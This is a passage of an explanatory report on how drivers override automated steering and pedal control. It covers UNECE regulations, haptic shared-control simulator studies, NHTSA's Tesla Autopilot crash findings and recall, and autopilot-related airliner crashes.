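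France, Germany and Korea gained experience with the 2018 rules and, with Japan, proposed changes to how laboratories take measurements. As GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) describes, the proposal set a minimum sampling rate of 100 Hz for dynamic tests and let laboratories measure the override torque with either a sensor inside the car or an external device, such as a robot that turns the steering wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* shows that both changes became part of the regulation in 2020.

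The sampling rate matters because resistance can peak briefly. At 100 Hz, a peak that lasts a twentieth of a second produces about five readings. At 10 Hz, the whole peak could fall between two readings, and a car that exceeded the limit would pass.

The choice of device can also affect the result. A robot, unlike a human driver, can turn the wheel the same way every time. The car's own sensor may be the one the system uses to detect overrides, but a laboratory that uses it depends on the manufacturer's calibration. If the device measures torque, the laboratory has to divide the reading by the wheel's radius to get the force. A reading of 9.4 N·m passes on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, where the force is 49.5 N, but fails on one with a radius of 0.17 m, where it is 55 N.

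How a car is prepared can affect a force measurement. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) describes a proposal about a separate test, which measures how hard the wheel is to turn after part of the steering has failed. At the manufacturer's request, the laboratory could first drive the car through up to ten figure-eights at 10 km/h.

Regulation 171 depends less on a fixed test for each function. The manufacturer describes the system's design, and the authority audits the safety documents and tests the system on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor the system once customers are using it. This approach suits systems that vary widely, but its results are harder to compare than single force readings from the same curve.

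### What happens when the driver uses the pedals or the indicator?

The regulations also cover drivers who press the accelerator. In a Level 2 car, this normally overrides only the speed control. However, under Regulation 171, the system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, so accelerating past that speed could also end the steering assistance. If the assistance stopped immediately while the driver's hands were off the wheel, nobody would be steering. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to plan for this, for example by having the system keep steering until the driver's hands are back on the wheel.

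Under Regulation 157, the car may ignore the driver's input, issue a transition demand or switch the system off, depending on what the driver does.

| What the driver does | How a Regulation 157 car responds |
|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and steers beyond the threshold | The system yields and switches off |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system | The system yields and switches off |
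| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | The system yields control of speed, keeps steering and issues a transition demand |
| Brakes more gently than the system, but beyond the threshold for accidental inputs | The system issues a transition demand |
| Presses the accelerator beyond that threshold without holding the wheel | The system may yield control of speed, and it issues a transition demand |
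| Switches on the indicator, beyond a similar threshold | The system issues a transition demand |

The first row and the pedal rows have two exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision, and it may respond differently after a severe failure. Pressing the accelerator also must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements, so a driver can't use it to make the car follow too closely while the system steers. The driver can always use the off switch, which is protected against accidental presses.

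The transition demand makes an accidental input less harmful. If a driver stretches a leg and touches the brake, the car warns them and keeps driving. By the formula for the best threshold, the pedals and the indicator can therefore have lower thresholds than if they switched the system off.

Even a needless transition demand can end with the car stopping. The car must escalate its warnings within four seconds, and it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't take over. A sleeping driver with a foot on the wrong pedal could therefore stop the car on a motorway. UNECE requires thresholds for the pedals and the indicator for this reason, but it leaves the figures to the manufacturer, as it does for steering.

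Once the car has issued a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, the driver no longer has to push hard to switch the system off. Taking hold of the wheel in response is enough, provided the car confirms the driver is attentive. A hand on the wheel is much more likely to be deliberate at this point than it was a few seconds before the request.

Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that logs steering, braking and accelerator overrides separately, and makes separate entries for transition demands that followed a pedal input or use of the indicator. These records could help manufacturers find out how often their thresholds produce accidental overrides, which they need to know to calculate the best threshold. But an entry for a steering override doesn't show whether the driver meant it, so someone would have to compare it with other evidence, such as whether the driver immediately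 switched the system back on.

### Do all cars have to meet the same limit?

Two new cars may be approved under different versions of Regulation 79, because its 2018 text does not let countries refuse approval under an earlier series of amendments. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists proposals from June 2026 to amend three existing series of the regulation and add a new one.

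The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which set no maximum force for overriding lane centring.

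## What do haptic shared-control experiments show about how much a system should push back?

The 50 N limit caps how hard a system may resist the driver, but a carmaker still has to decide whether to use 40 N, 10 N or almost nothing. Much of the evidence comes from haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system turn the same steering wheel at the same time and the driver feels the system's torque through it. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi et al., 2020) compares this to two people moving a piece of furniture. The driver can take over by tightening their grip and tensing their arms, or let the system steer by relaxing, without having to switch anything off.

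### How do a driver and a system share a steering wheel?

The system calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on its planned path. A motor then applies a torque proportional to the difference between that angle and the wheel's actual angle, like a spring pulling the wheel towards the system's angle. The driver can let the wheel turn or hold it at a different angle. The wheel settles where the driver's torque cancels the motor's.

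Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, use this equation for the system:

system's torque = K × (system's angle − actual angle)

K is the system's stiffness, or how much torque it adds for each degree of difference. Griffiths and Gillespie also treat the driver's grip as a spring. If D is the driver's stiffness, and we ignore the steering's natural tendency to return to the centre, the torques cancel when:

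actual angle = (K × system's angle + D × driver's angle) / (K + D)

This is an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness.

Suppose the system is holding the wheel straight, at 0°, and the driver turns it to 20° to avoid a pothole.

| System's stiffness (N·m per degree) | Driver's stiffness (N·m per degree) | Where the wheel settles | Torque the driver applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 (relaxed) | 6.7° | 0.67 N·m |
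| 0.1 | 0.3 (tense) | 15° | 1.5 N·m |
| 0.2 | 0.05 (relaxed) | 4° | 0.8 N·m |
| 0.2 | 0.3 (tense) | 12° | 2.4 N·m |

A driver who sees that the car is still heading for the pothole will keep turning the wheel. Holding it at 20° takes 2 N·m against the softer system and 4 N·m against the stiffer one, or about 11 N and 21 N at the rim of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m. Engineers call this torque against the system the conflict torque, and they call the system's stiffness the level of haptic authority. If the stiffness were infinite, the driver could not move the wheel away from the system's angle.

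### How does this differ from a threshold?

Suppose the softer system instead switches off when the driver's torque reaches 2 N·m. Up to that point it feels the same. But to hold the wheel at 20°, a tense driver has to aim their hands at about 27°. When the resistance disappears, the wheel moves towards 27° until the driver reacts, so they may turn it up to a third further than they meant to. With haptic shared control, the resistance never disappears during the manoeuvre, so the wheel doesn't jump.

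If a knee accidentally presses on the wheel with 0.5 N·m of torque while the driver's hands are off it, the softer system lets the wheel turn by 5° and steers back once the knee moves away. A system with a threshold of 0.4 N·m would switch off.

With haptic shared control, designers therefore choose a stiffness instead of a threshold. A soft system lets a knock to the wheel move the car further, while a stiff one makes the driver work harder to correct a mistake. The driver has to keep hold of the wheel, so the method suits Level 2 better than Level 3, where the driver may be doing something else.

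George and colleagues used their simulator to compare the mode that gave the driver full control at a light touch with one in which the driver's and the automation's torques always acted together. After each drive, participants answered questions about the automation on a scale from 1 to 10. They had no pedals, so they could avoid trouble only by steering.

### Is sharing the wheel safer than pressing a button?

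Bhardwaj and colleagues asked 11 people, ten men and one woman aged 23 to 40, to drive a simulated military vehicle along the centre line of a road at 36 km/h. Each run took about 90 seconds and had ten obstacles on the centre line. The driver and the automation could each detect only eight of them, but no obstacle was hidden from both. An obstacle came into view 40 m ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid it.

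The participants drove three runs with each of three ways of sharing control:

- With the **button**, the automation steered until the driver pressed a red button on the wheel. Another press switched it back on.
- With **automatic takeover**, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and turned the wheel itself. It switched off after passing the obstacle.
- With **haptic sharing**, the driver kept both hands on the wheel and the automation applied torque throughout.

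This table shows how many obstacles they hit.

| | Button | Automatic takeover | Haptic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could detect the obstacle | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) |
| Only the automation could detect it | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Only the driver could detect it | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) |
| All obstacles | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

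Haptic sharing had the fewest collisions, but the main effect of the control scheme was not statistically significant (p = 0.398). Differences this large would be unsurprising even if the schemes were equally safe on average. The scheme's effect did depend significantly on who could detect the obstacle (interaction p = 0.036), because of the 19 collisions under automatic takeover with obstacles that the driver couldn't see. For those obstacles, automatic takeover was significantly worse than both other schemes.

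The experiment doesn't show that haptic sharing prevents more collisions than a button. Haptic sharing had one fewer collision than the button when only the automation could detect the obstacle, and one more when only the driver could. If the 66 trials were independent, 3 collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

The 19 collisions happened because drivers overrode a system that was right. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel when the automation turned it to avoid something they couldn't see. This happened even though the automation used a stiffer controller in this scheme than in the other two. With the button, the automation was already steering, and drivers let it continue. So whether drivers accept the system's steering seems to depend on who was steering before the disagreement, as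 well as on how hard the system pushes. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that the result could be very different with steer-by-wire, where the automation can turn the road wheels without turning the steering wheel.

### What was wrong with the button?

Bhardwaj and colleagues base their case against the button on how drivers steered when they successfully avoided an obstacle. The researchers measured the vehicle's distance from the obstacle when it had moved 1 m off the centre line, and how far it strayed from that line during the whole manoeuvre. Moving off the line earlier suggests the driver was better prepared, and straying less suggests a more efficient manoeuvre.

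| | Button | Automatic takeover | Haptic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before the obstacle, all obstacles | 10.4 m | 10.5 m | 11.3 m |
| Distance before the obstacle, only the driver could detect it | 8.3 m | 11.0 m | 9.7 m |
| Typical deviation from the centre line, all obstacles | 2.63 m | 2.74 m | 2.48 m |
| Typical deviation, only the driver could detect it | 3.15 m | 2.69 m | 2.87 m |

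Across all obstacles, haptic sharing did better than the button on both measures, but the differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 for distance and 0.049 for deviation). When only the driver could detect the obstacle, drivers with a button moved off the line 2.7 m later than those who were already steering under automatic takeover. At 36 km/h, that is about a quarter of a second. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that drivers took time to realise the automation had missed the obstacle and to press the button.

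The quarter-second delay made no measurable difference to collisions here, but it could matter at higher speeds. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 10 m during the delay. There is therefore evidence that the button delays a correction and makes it less tidy, but not that it causes more crashes.

Adding a second controller also caused some collisions. Participants driving alone avoided all 264 obstacles they could see, but when they shared control, they hit 9 of the 594 that both they and the automation could detect, or 1.5%. If the collision rate had been the same for participants driving alone, their chance of avoiding all 264 would have been about 2%, assuming independent trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the extra controller to a back-seat driver who distracts the person at the wheel.

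Participants knew that two obstacles in each run would be invisible to them and that the automation would miss another two. They met an obstacle every four or five seconds, so they had little time to get bored or forget that the automation could fail. A driver who hasn't seen a fault for months might take much longer to press a button, but might also relax too much while sharing the wheel. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that rare faults would probably produce different behaviour, so even the ranking of the three schemes might change.

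They also suspect that their haptic system was too stiff. Drivers sharing the wheel strayed 2.87 m when they had to correct the automation, compared with 2.17 m when the automation was avoiding something they couldn't see. The experiment tested only one stiffness for haptic sharing, so it can't show how much better a softer system would have been.

### Can a very gentle system still make overrides fail?

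An earlier experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, used much less force. Its system had a stiffness of about 0.02 N·m per degree and a maximum torque of 0.82 N·m. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that maximum is about 4 N at the rim, less than a tenth of the UN limit.

Eleven people aged 20 to 63 steered a simulated car along a yellow centre line at 24 km/h. The system helped them follow the line but could not detect the 30 obstacles on it. Each participant drove with and without help under three conditions: driving normally, driving with the screen blank except for one-second glimpses they could request, and driving while identifying which of three speakers had played a sound.

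| | Change in steering error between obstacles | Obstacles hit without help | Obstacles hit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | −30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| One-second glimpses | −41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Identifying sounds | −38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

With help, drivers followed the road more closely, requested 29% fewer glimpses and responded to the sounds 18 milliseconds faster. But they hit more obstacles. In normal driving, collisions rose significantly, from about 2 to about 9 out of 330. With one-second glimpses, the increase was statistically significant on only one of the paper's two tests, and while drivers were identifying sounds, it was not significant.

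These drivers were almost certainly strong enough to push 4 N. One possible explanation is that they aimed for the same steering angle as usual and the wheel turned slightly less. By the formula above, a tense driver who aims for 20° against this system gets only 18.7°, which could matter if they had planned to clear the obstacle by a few centimetres. Another is that they may have paid less attention to the road because they had help. Griffiths and Gillespie don't choose between such explanations, and say that worse obstacle avoidance is a natural consequence of a system that steers towards a line without detecting the obstacles on it.

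A car could easily pass a 50 N test and still cause some of the driver's interventions to fail. To find these failures, a laboratory would have to expose drivers to hazards the system can't detect and compare how many they hit with it on and off. Griffiths and Gillespie suggest adding sensors that turn off the assistance and warn the driver when they detect an obstacle, but this would help only with obstacles the sensors detect.

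### Should the system push harder near the edge of the lane?

A fixed stiffness has to work both on a wide, empty road and when the car is about to leave its lane. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) tested a system at Delft University of Technology that became stiffer as the car came closer to leaving its lane.

They used time rather than distance because a car near the edge of its lane may be safe if it is travelling parallel to the edge. An earlier system that stiffened the wheel whenever the car moved away from a reference path had increased conflict between drivers and the automation. Drivers are often content to be slightly off-centre and see no reason for the wheel to resist them.

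If the car had more than two seconds before it would cross the edge, the new system's stiffness was 0.0085 N·m per degree, the same as the simulator's ordinary steering. In the last two seconds it rose along a smooth curve:

stiffness = 0.0085 + 0.017 × [1 + cos((time left + 2) × π/4)]

With one second left, the stiffness was about 0.0135 N·m per degree. It rose to 0.0255 at the edge and was capped there so that the driver could still overrule the system. Zwaan and colleagues chose that maximum because drivers complained about higher values.

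Fourteen people drove along a road with wide and narrow sections, once without assistance and once with each of four controllers. Two controllers kept a constant stiffness, one low and one high. The other two were adaptive: a symmetric one that stiffened against steering in both directions, and an asymmetric one that stiffened only against steering towards the nearby edge.

The adaptive controllers produced significantly less conflict torque than the stiff one on narrow sections. The four controllers did not differ significantly in safety margins, which Zwaan and colleagues measured by how close drivers came to crossing the edge in their worst moments.

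The stiff system had no detectable safety benefit, so this result doesn't show that adaptive stiffness combines the benefits of soft and stiff systems. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018), a thesis with fuller results, found that the simple low-stiffness controller had about as little conflict as the adaptive ones. The symmetric adaptive controller gave a better safety margin than the low-stiffness one in narrow curves, but otherwise a designer could have achieved much the same results by leaving the stiffness low.

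The stiff system also took more effort to use. In wide curves, drivers spent 30% of their time working against it, compared with 11% for the other controllers. On narrow sections, however, they reversed the wheel more often with the low-stiffness system than with the stiff or adaptive ones, which suggests they had to make more corrections themselves. Drivers did not rate any of the four controllers as significantly more useful or satisfying than another.

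Zwaan suggests the stiff controller may have failed to improve safety because its planned path cut corners more sharply than the drivers did. If the path runs close to the edge, holding drivers to it more firmly is unlikely to keep them further away.

In the pothole example, when the driver steers towards the edge of the lane to avoid the hole, the time to crossing falls and the wheel stiffens against them, even with the asymmetric controller. At the highest stiffness, this would add only about 0.5 N·m at 20°, so the driver could easily continue. But a much stiffer system based on the same principle would make this override hardest when the driver needed it.

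### Does it matter more where the system is steering?

Stiffness creates no conflict if the driver and the system choose the same steering angle, so another way to reduce the driver's effort is to plan a path the driver would have chosen.

Delft researchers have developed a controller with four separate settings for this purpose:

- The **reference** is the path that the system tries to follow.
- The **level of haptic support** is how much of the torque needed for the next curve the system supplies in advance.
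- The **strength of haptic feedback** is how strongly it corrects the car when it leaves the reference.
- The **level of haptic authority** is its stiffness around the chosen steering angle.

Many older controllers provide torque only after they detect or predict an error. The driver gets no help until the car drifts, and a driver who turns into a curve early feels the wheel pull back. Haptic support instead helps steer through the curve even when the car is exactly on its path.

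*A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) compared this design with an older controller that steered towards the centre line. Sixteen drivers followed a curved road at 86 km/h. With the new controller, conflicts were 2.3 times less common and the driver's average torque was 3.2 times lower. Neither controller had added stiffness, so the improvement came from the path and the way the system supplied its torque.

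The comparison favoured the new controller, because Scholtens and colleagues had based its path on the average path of the same 16 people. Other drivers might have disagreed with it more often. Conflict fell sharply, but the participants didn't rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than the old one.

Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, found that acceptance rose with the level of haptic support, up to the highest level tested. They report that conflict fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%. Huijsing's thesis, *Haptic steering support* (2022), reports the same figures and describes the experiment. Eighteen people drove through 12 curves at 80 km/h with six levels of support, from none to all the torque that the system calculated it needed for the curves. The stiffness stayed the same throughout.

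The two percentages have different baselines and measure different things. The 70% reduction is in the strength and duration, combined, of opposition between drivers and the system, from the lowest level of support to the highest. The 81% reduction is in driver effort at the highest level, compared with manual driving. Huijsing calculated effort by adding up the driver's squared torque over the drive, so the typical torque fell by about 56% (√0.19 is about 0.44).

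Huijsing also simulated changes in stiffness and path. Doubling the steering stiffness raised the average conflict torque from 0.013 to 0.043 N·m, and tripling it raised the torque to 0.091 N·m. At the highest stiffness, the simulated car briefly left the road. In a separate simulation with unchanged stiffness, conflict torque rose from 0.012 to 0.076 N·m when the driver wanted to cut corners more sharply than the system did.

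A poor choice of path could therefore cause almost as much conflict as tripling the stiffness. Unlike a real driver, the simulated one couldn't tense or relax its arms in response, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

### Is less conflict always better?

Conflict torque is a useful measure of wasted effort, but it can be low either because the driver agrees with the system or because the driver has stopped trying to steer. In Huijsing's experiment, the driver's torque counted as a conflict only if it opposed the system's torque and exceeded a tenth of the system's maximum. A driver who rested their hands on the wheel would have registered almost no conflict, even if the system was steering badly.

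This matters most at the highest level of support, where the system could steer through the curves without the driver. Zwaan had set support at 80% to keep drivers involved. Huijsing's participants preferred 100%, but they drove in daylight on an empty road, and there were no hidden obstacles for the system to miss. The results show that people like a system that does most of the steering when it steers correctly, but they don't show how well people would override its mistakes.

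Researchers could combine the Delft settings with the hidden obstacles of the Michigan experiments. If high support reduced conflict but caused more collisions with obstacles that only the driver could see, the lower conflict would suggest complacency. If collisions stayed the same, there would be a good case for strong support with low stiffness.

The forces in the Delft experiments were also small. In Zwaan's experiment, average conflict torques stayed below 0.1 N·m, or about half a newton at the rim. The results therefore can't show whether a driver could cope with 30 N or 50 N during a real emergency. The simulators didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the sideways acceleration of a real car.

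Most participants were young. They were 23 to 28 in Scholtens and colleagues' study, had a median age of 25 in Huijsing's, and were all current or former Delft students in Zwaan's. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which used haptic shared control to teach race driving, recruited a larger sample of 48 people at the University of Michigan, but their average age was only 23. Of these, 37 had driven a race car or go-kart and 32 had already taken part in tests related to shared control. People like this are probably quicker than average to understand a wheel that turns by itself, and few are likely to have weak or painful hands.

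### What happens when the support suddenly disappears?

Even a helpful system can leave the driver worse off if it stops without warning. In a simulator experiment, 32 people drove at 100 km/h with different kinds of steering support, which shut off about a second and a half before a bend. For comparison, the drivers had taken an identical bend earlier with the support on.

| Type of support | Largest distance from the lane centre with support on | Largest distance after it shut off |
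|---|---|---|
| None | 44 cm | 46 cm |
| Only when the system predicted an error of at least 50 cm | 42 cm | 46 cm |
| Continuous | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Continuous, at double strength | 27 cm | 68 cm |

On average, drivers with the strongest support steered best while it worked and worst after it stopped. After losing it, they strayed significantly further than they did when driving without any support. After losing ordinary continuous support, the increase over manual driving was not significant.

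The lane was 3.6 m wide, so a car 1.8 m wide would have 90 cm to spare on each side. An average driver who lost the strongest support would still have stayed in the lane, with about 22 cm to spare. The drivers also recovered quickly. But they knew that the support might fail, and they faced no traffic.

The effect seems to depend on how each person used the system. When the support was strongest, some drivers resisted the torque while others almost let go of the wheel. After the system failed, drivers who had been holding the wheel firmly tended to end up nearer the inside of the bend, and those with a lighter hold nearer the outside. A driver who has let the system steer must notice that it has stopped and start turning the wheel, and the car runs wide in the meantime.

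Support that acts only when the car strays avoids most of this problem, because drivers still do nearly all the steering themselves. But Zwaan notes that drivers disliked an earlier system of this kind because they found it hard to predict, and that it could make the steering oscillate as the support switched on and off. In the experiment with 32 drivers, people also found this type of support less satisfying than continuous support.

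These after-effects make an accidental disengagement worse. The stronger the support, the more the driver may depend on it, and the further the car may stray if a knee switches it off. A designer who wants strong support therefore has a reason not to let a light touch switch it off. Haptic shared control avoids this by keeping the support on while the driver departs from the system's steering angle.

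When a system has to switch off, it could reduce its torque gradually so that the driver feels the change and has time to take over. But if the driver is overriding a mistake, the system would keep pushing in the wrong direction while its torque faded. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m during a one-second fade. The torque could instead fade slowly when the driver is holding the wheel lightly and quickly when the driver is steering hard against the system.

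## What have crashes shown about overrides that were accidental and overrides that failed?

In the simulator, drivers who suddenly lost steering support ran wide on a bend but stayed in their lane. On public roads, some drivers have crashed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 that initial reports had linked to Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines lane centring, which Tesla calls Autosteer, with adaptive cruise control. This table shows how NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classified the crashes.

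| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver overrode the steering inadvertently | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using FSD Beta, a more ambitious Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
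| The crash was unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary of the investigation, bases its conclusions on the first three groups, which total 467 crashes.

### How did a steering override lead to a crash?

In the 111 override crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer without meaning to or without noticing. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering it. NHTSA describes two ways this happened. In some cases the driver pushed the wheel beyond the override threshold and the car then drifted out of its lane. In others, intermittent steering inputs added up to a change of direction. Most of these cars ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

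NHTSA analysed 55 of the 111 crashes in detail, using event data recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

A car can leave its lane much sooner than that. Suppose it is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle of a lane, with 85 cm to spare on each side, and the driver's push leaves it pointing 1° away from the road's direction. It drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and starts to leave the lane after 1.6 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the same car would leave its lane after about 1.3 seconds if it went straight on.

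Losing only the automated steering is harder to notice than losing the cruise control as well. If the cruise control had also switched off, the car would have begun to slow down. At 1.5 m/s², it would have lost 16 km/h in three seconds, and the driver would probably have felt the change almost immediately. With the cruise control still on, the speed, the engine or motor noise and the gap to the car ahead all stay the same, so a driver who is looking elsewhere has good reason to think that the car is still driving itself.

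This is a drawback of letting a steering override leave the cruise control on. A clear sound when the steering support stops would warn the driver without slowing the car in front of other traffic, but the driver would still have only a second or two to respond.

The case for a light override at Level 2 depends on the driver watching the road. In these crashes, many drivers apparently weren't. NHTSA names inattention, combined with the design of Autopilot, as the key contributor.

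NHTSA doesn't say how much force cancelled Autosteer, so its findings can't show whether a somewhat higher threshold would have prevented many of the crashes. They also can't show how many drivers were pushing on the wheel only to prove their hands were on it.

### How often did nobody intervene?

In the 211 frontal crashes, by contrast, Autopilot didn't respond properly to something in the car's path, and the driver didn't correct it in time. NHTSA analysed 143 frontal crashes in detail and could estimate, for 109 of them, how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

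| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 153 m in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 113 m to stop, so on a dry road most of these drivers could probably have stopped before reaching a stationary obstacle.

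NHTSA could also check what the driver did in 135 of the incidents. In 82% of them, the driver began braking less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver began steering that late or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

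These interventions failed because they came too late or never came at all. These figures show no sign that drivers pushed hard on the wheel and found it too stiff. Lowering the override force by 10 N would not have directly helped a driver who never turned the wheel. It might have helped indirectly, if drivers stay more involved when it is easier to steer alongside the system, but these crashes don't test that.

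The drivers had also passed the engagement checks that Autopilot used at the time. A driver can therefore pass a check for hands on the wheel without being ready to override the car.

### What can't the crash counts show?

NHTSA's sample has 211 crashes involving failed interventions and 111 involving accidental overrides, but these counts don't show how often each occurs. Most accidental overrides probably end with the driver noticing and steering back, and nobody counts those. If there were 10 million accidental overrides over these years, about one in 90,000 led to a crash in the sample. If there were only 100,000, about one in 900 did. The counts are compatible with both, and they also don't show how many times a driver prevented a crash by overriding Autopilot.

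Tesla also doesn't hear about every crash. Its cars send crash data only if they have a mobile connection and the antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. A car that drifts off the road and scrapes along a barrier may never appear in the data. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report crashes, so NHTSA did not simply compare the number of reports from each company.

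The classification also required some judgement, because logs don't record what a driver intended. For the later 510 crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

The evidence for a difference in severity is stronger. Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, compared with none of the 111 override crashes. If the two kinds had been equally likely to kill someone, the chance of finding no fatal crash among the 111 would have been less than 0.1%. The difference is physically plausible, because a car that hits a stopped lorry at full speed loses much more speed at once than one that scrapes a barrier. But a designer needs to know the average harm per accidental override, including the harmless ones, and that remains unknown.

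### Did the recall fix the problem?

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), it acknowledged that a driver who doesn't realise Autosteer has been cancelled may be more likely to crash. It added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on drivers when they engaged Autosteer and when they used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer. Tesla did not specify any change to the force needed to override the steering or to what a steering override cancels.

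Most of these measures are meant to keep the driver attentive, which should help with both errors. More prominent visual alerts may help less when a driver accidentally cancels Autosteer while looking at a phone.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, 98.8% of the total, had received the recall update by January 2026. NHTSA had doubts about whether the update worked, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in the three main categories, none with a reported injury, and worrying results from preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates that seemed relevant without making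 them part of the recall.

A count of twenty crashes can't show whether the crash rate rose or fell without a figure for distance driven. As of December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to the query.

### Eastern 401: the autopilot stopped holding altitude

Airliners had similar problems decades earlier, and their flight recorders captured the events almost second by second. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to find out what was wrong. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later from their injuries.

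The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) explains how the autopilot could have stopped holding its altitude. If a pilot pushed or pulled the control column hard enough, the autopilot stayed on but held the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose pointed up or down) instead. The pilots could then change the pitch with light pressure on the controls.

This difference mattered once the engines lost power, because an autopilot holding altitude raises the nose to avoid descending, while one holding only pitch lets the aircraft sink.

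The recorders allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last five minutes:

- **288 seconds before impact**, the aircraft dipped slightly, just as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. It lost 100 feet, and the crew took about 30 seconds to correct this.
- **160 seconds before**, somebody began to reduce engine power. The NTSB thought that one or both pilots did so deliberately to control the speed, without checking the altitude.
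- **94 seconds before**, a half-second chord sounded because the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned it.
- **32 seconds before**, an air traffic controller, who had just seen an altitude of 900 feet on the radar display, asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back towards the airport.
- **7 seconds before**, the first officer said: "We did something to the altitude."

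The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments. It said it was "conceivable" that the captain had leaned on the column while turning to speak and accidentally disengaged the altitude hold, but it did not establish that this happened. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, attributes the crash to an inadvertent disconnection of the autopilot, although the NTSB had found that the autopilot was still on in its basic mode.

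One of the aircraft's two pitch computers released the altitude hold when the force on the control column reached 15 pounds (about 67 N), and the other at 20 pounds (about 89 N). Both exceed the 50 N that UNECE allows for a car's steering. But a person turning round in their seat can put some of their body weight on the column, so a threshold that feels heavy to a hand may not prevent an accidental override by a shoulder or an arm.

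If altitude hold was released this way, the crew had little chance of noticing from the controls. The lever that engaged the autopilot would have stayed in place, and no disconnect warning would have appeared. A light would have gone out, and the letters "ALT" would have disappeared from the pilots' panels. The mismatch between the computers could have made the release even harder to notice. With the first computer in use, a push between 15 and 20 pounds would have released altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as engaged. The NTSB believed the crew were probably using the second computer, in which case both panels would have been correct.

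Eastern also required crews to fly with the autopilot in its command modes, so the pilots had little experience with the basic mode, in which a light touch on the controls could change the aircraft's pitch. As in the Tesla crashes, the people in charge were busy with something else, and most of the automation was still working.

### Aeroflot 593: the autopilot gave up the roll

On 22 March 1994, an Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong when one of its captains let his children take turns in his seat. His 15-year-old son turned the control wheel while the autopilot was on. A few minutes later the aircraft hit a hillside in Siberia, and all 75 people on board died.

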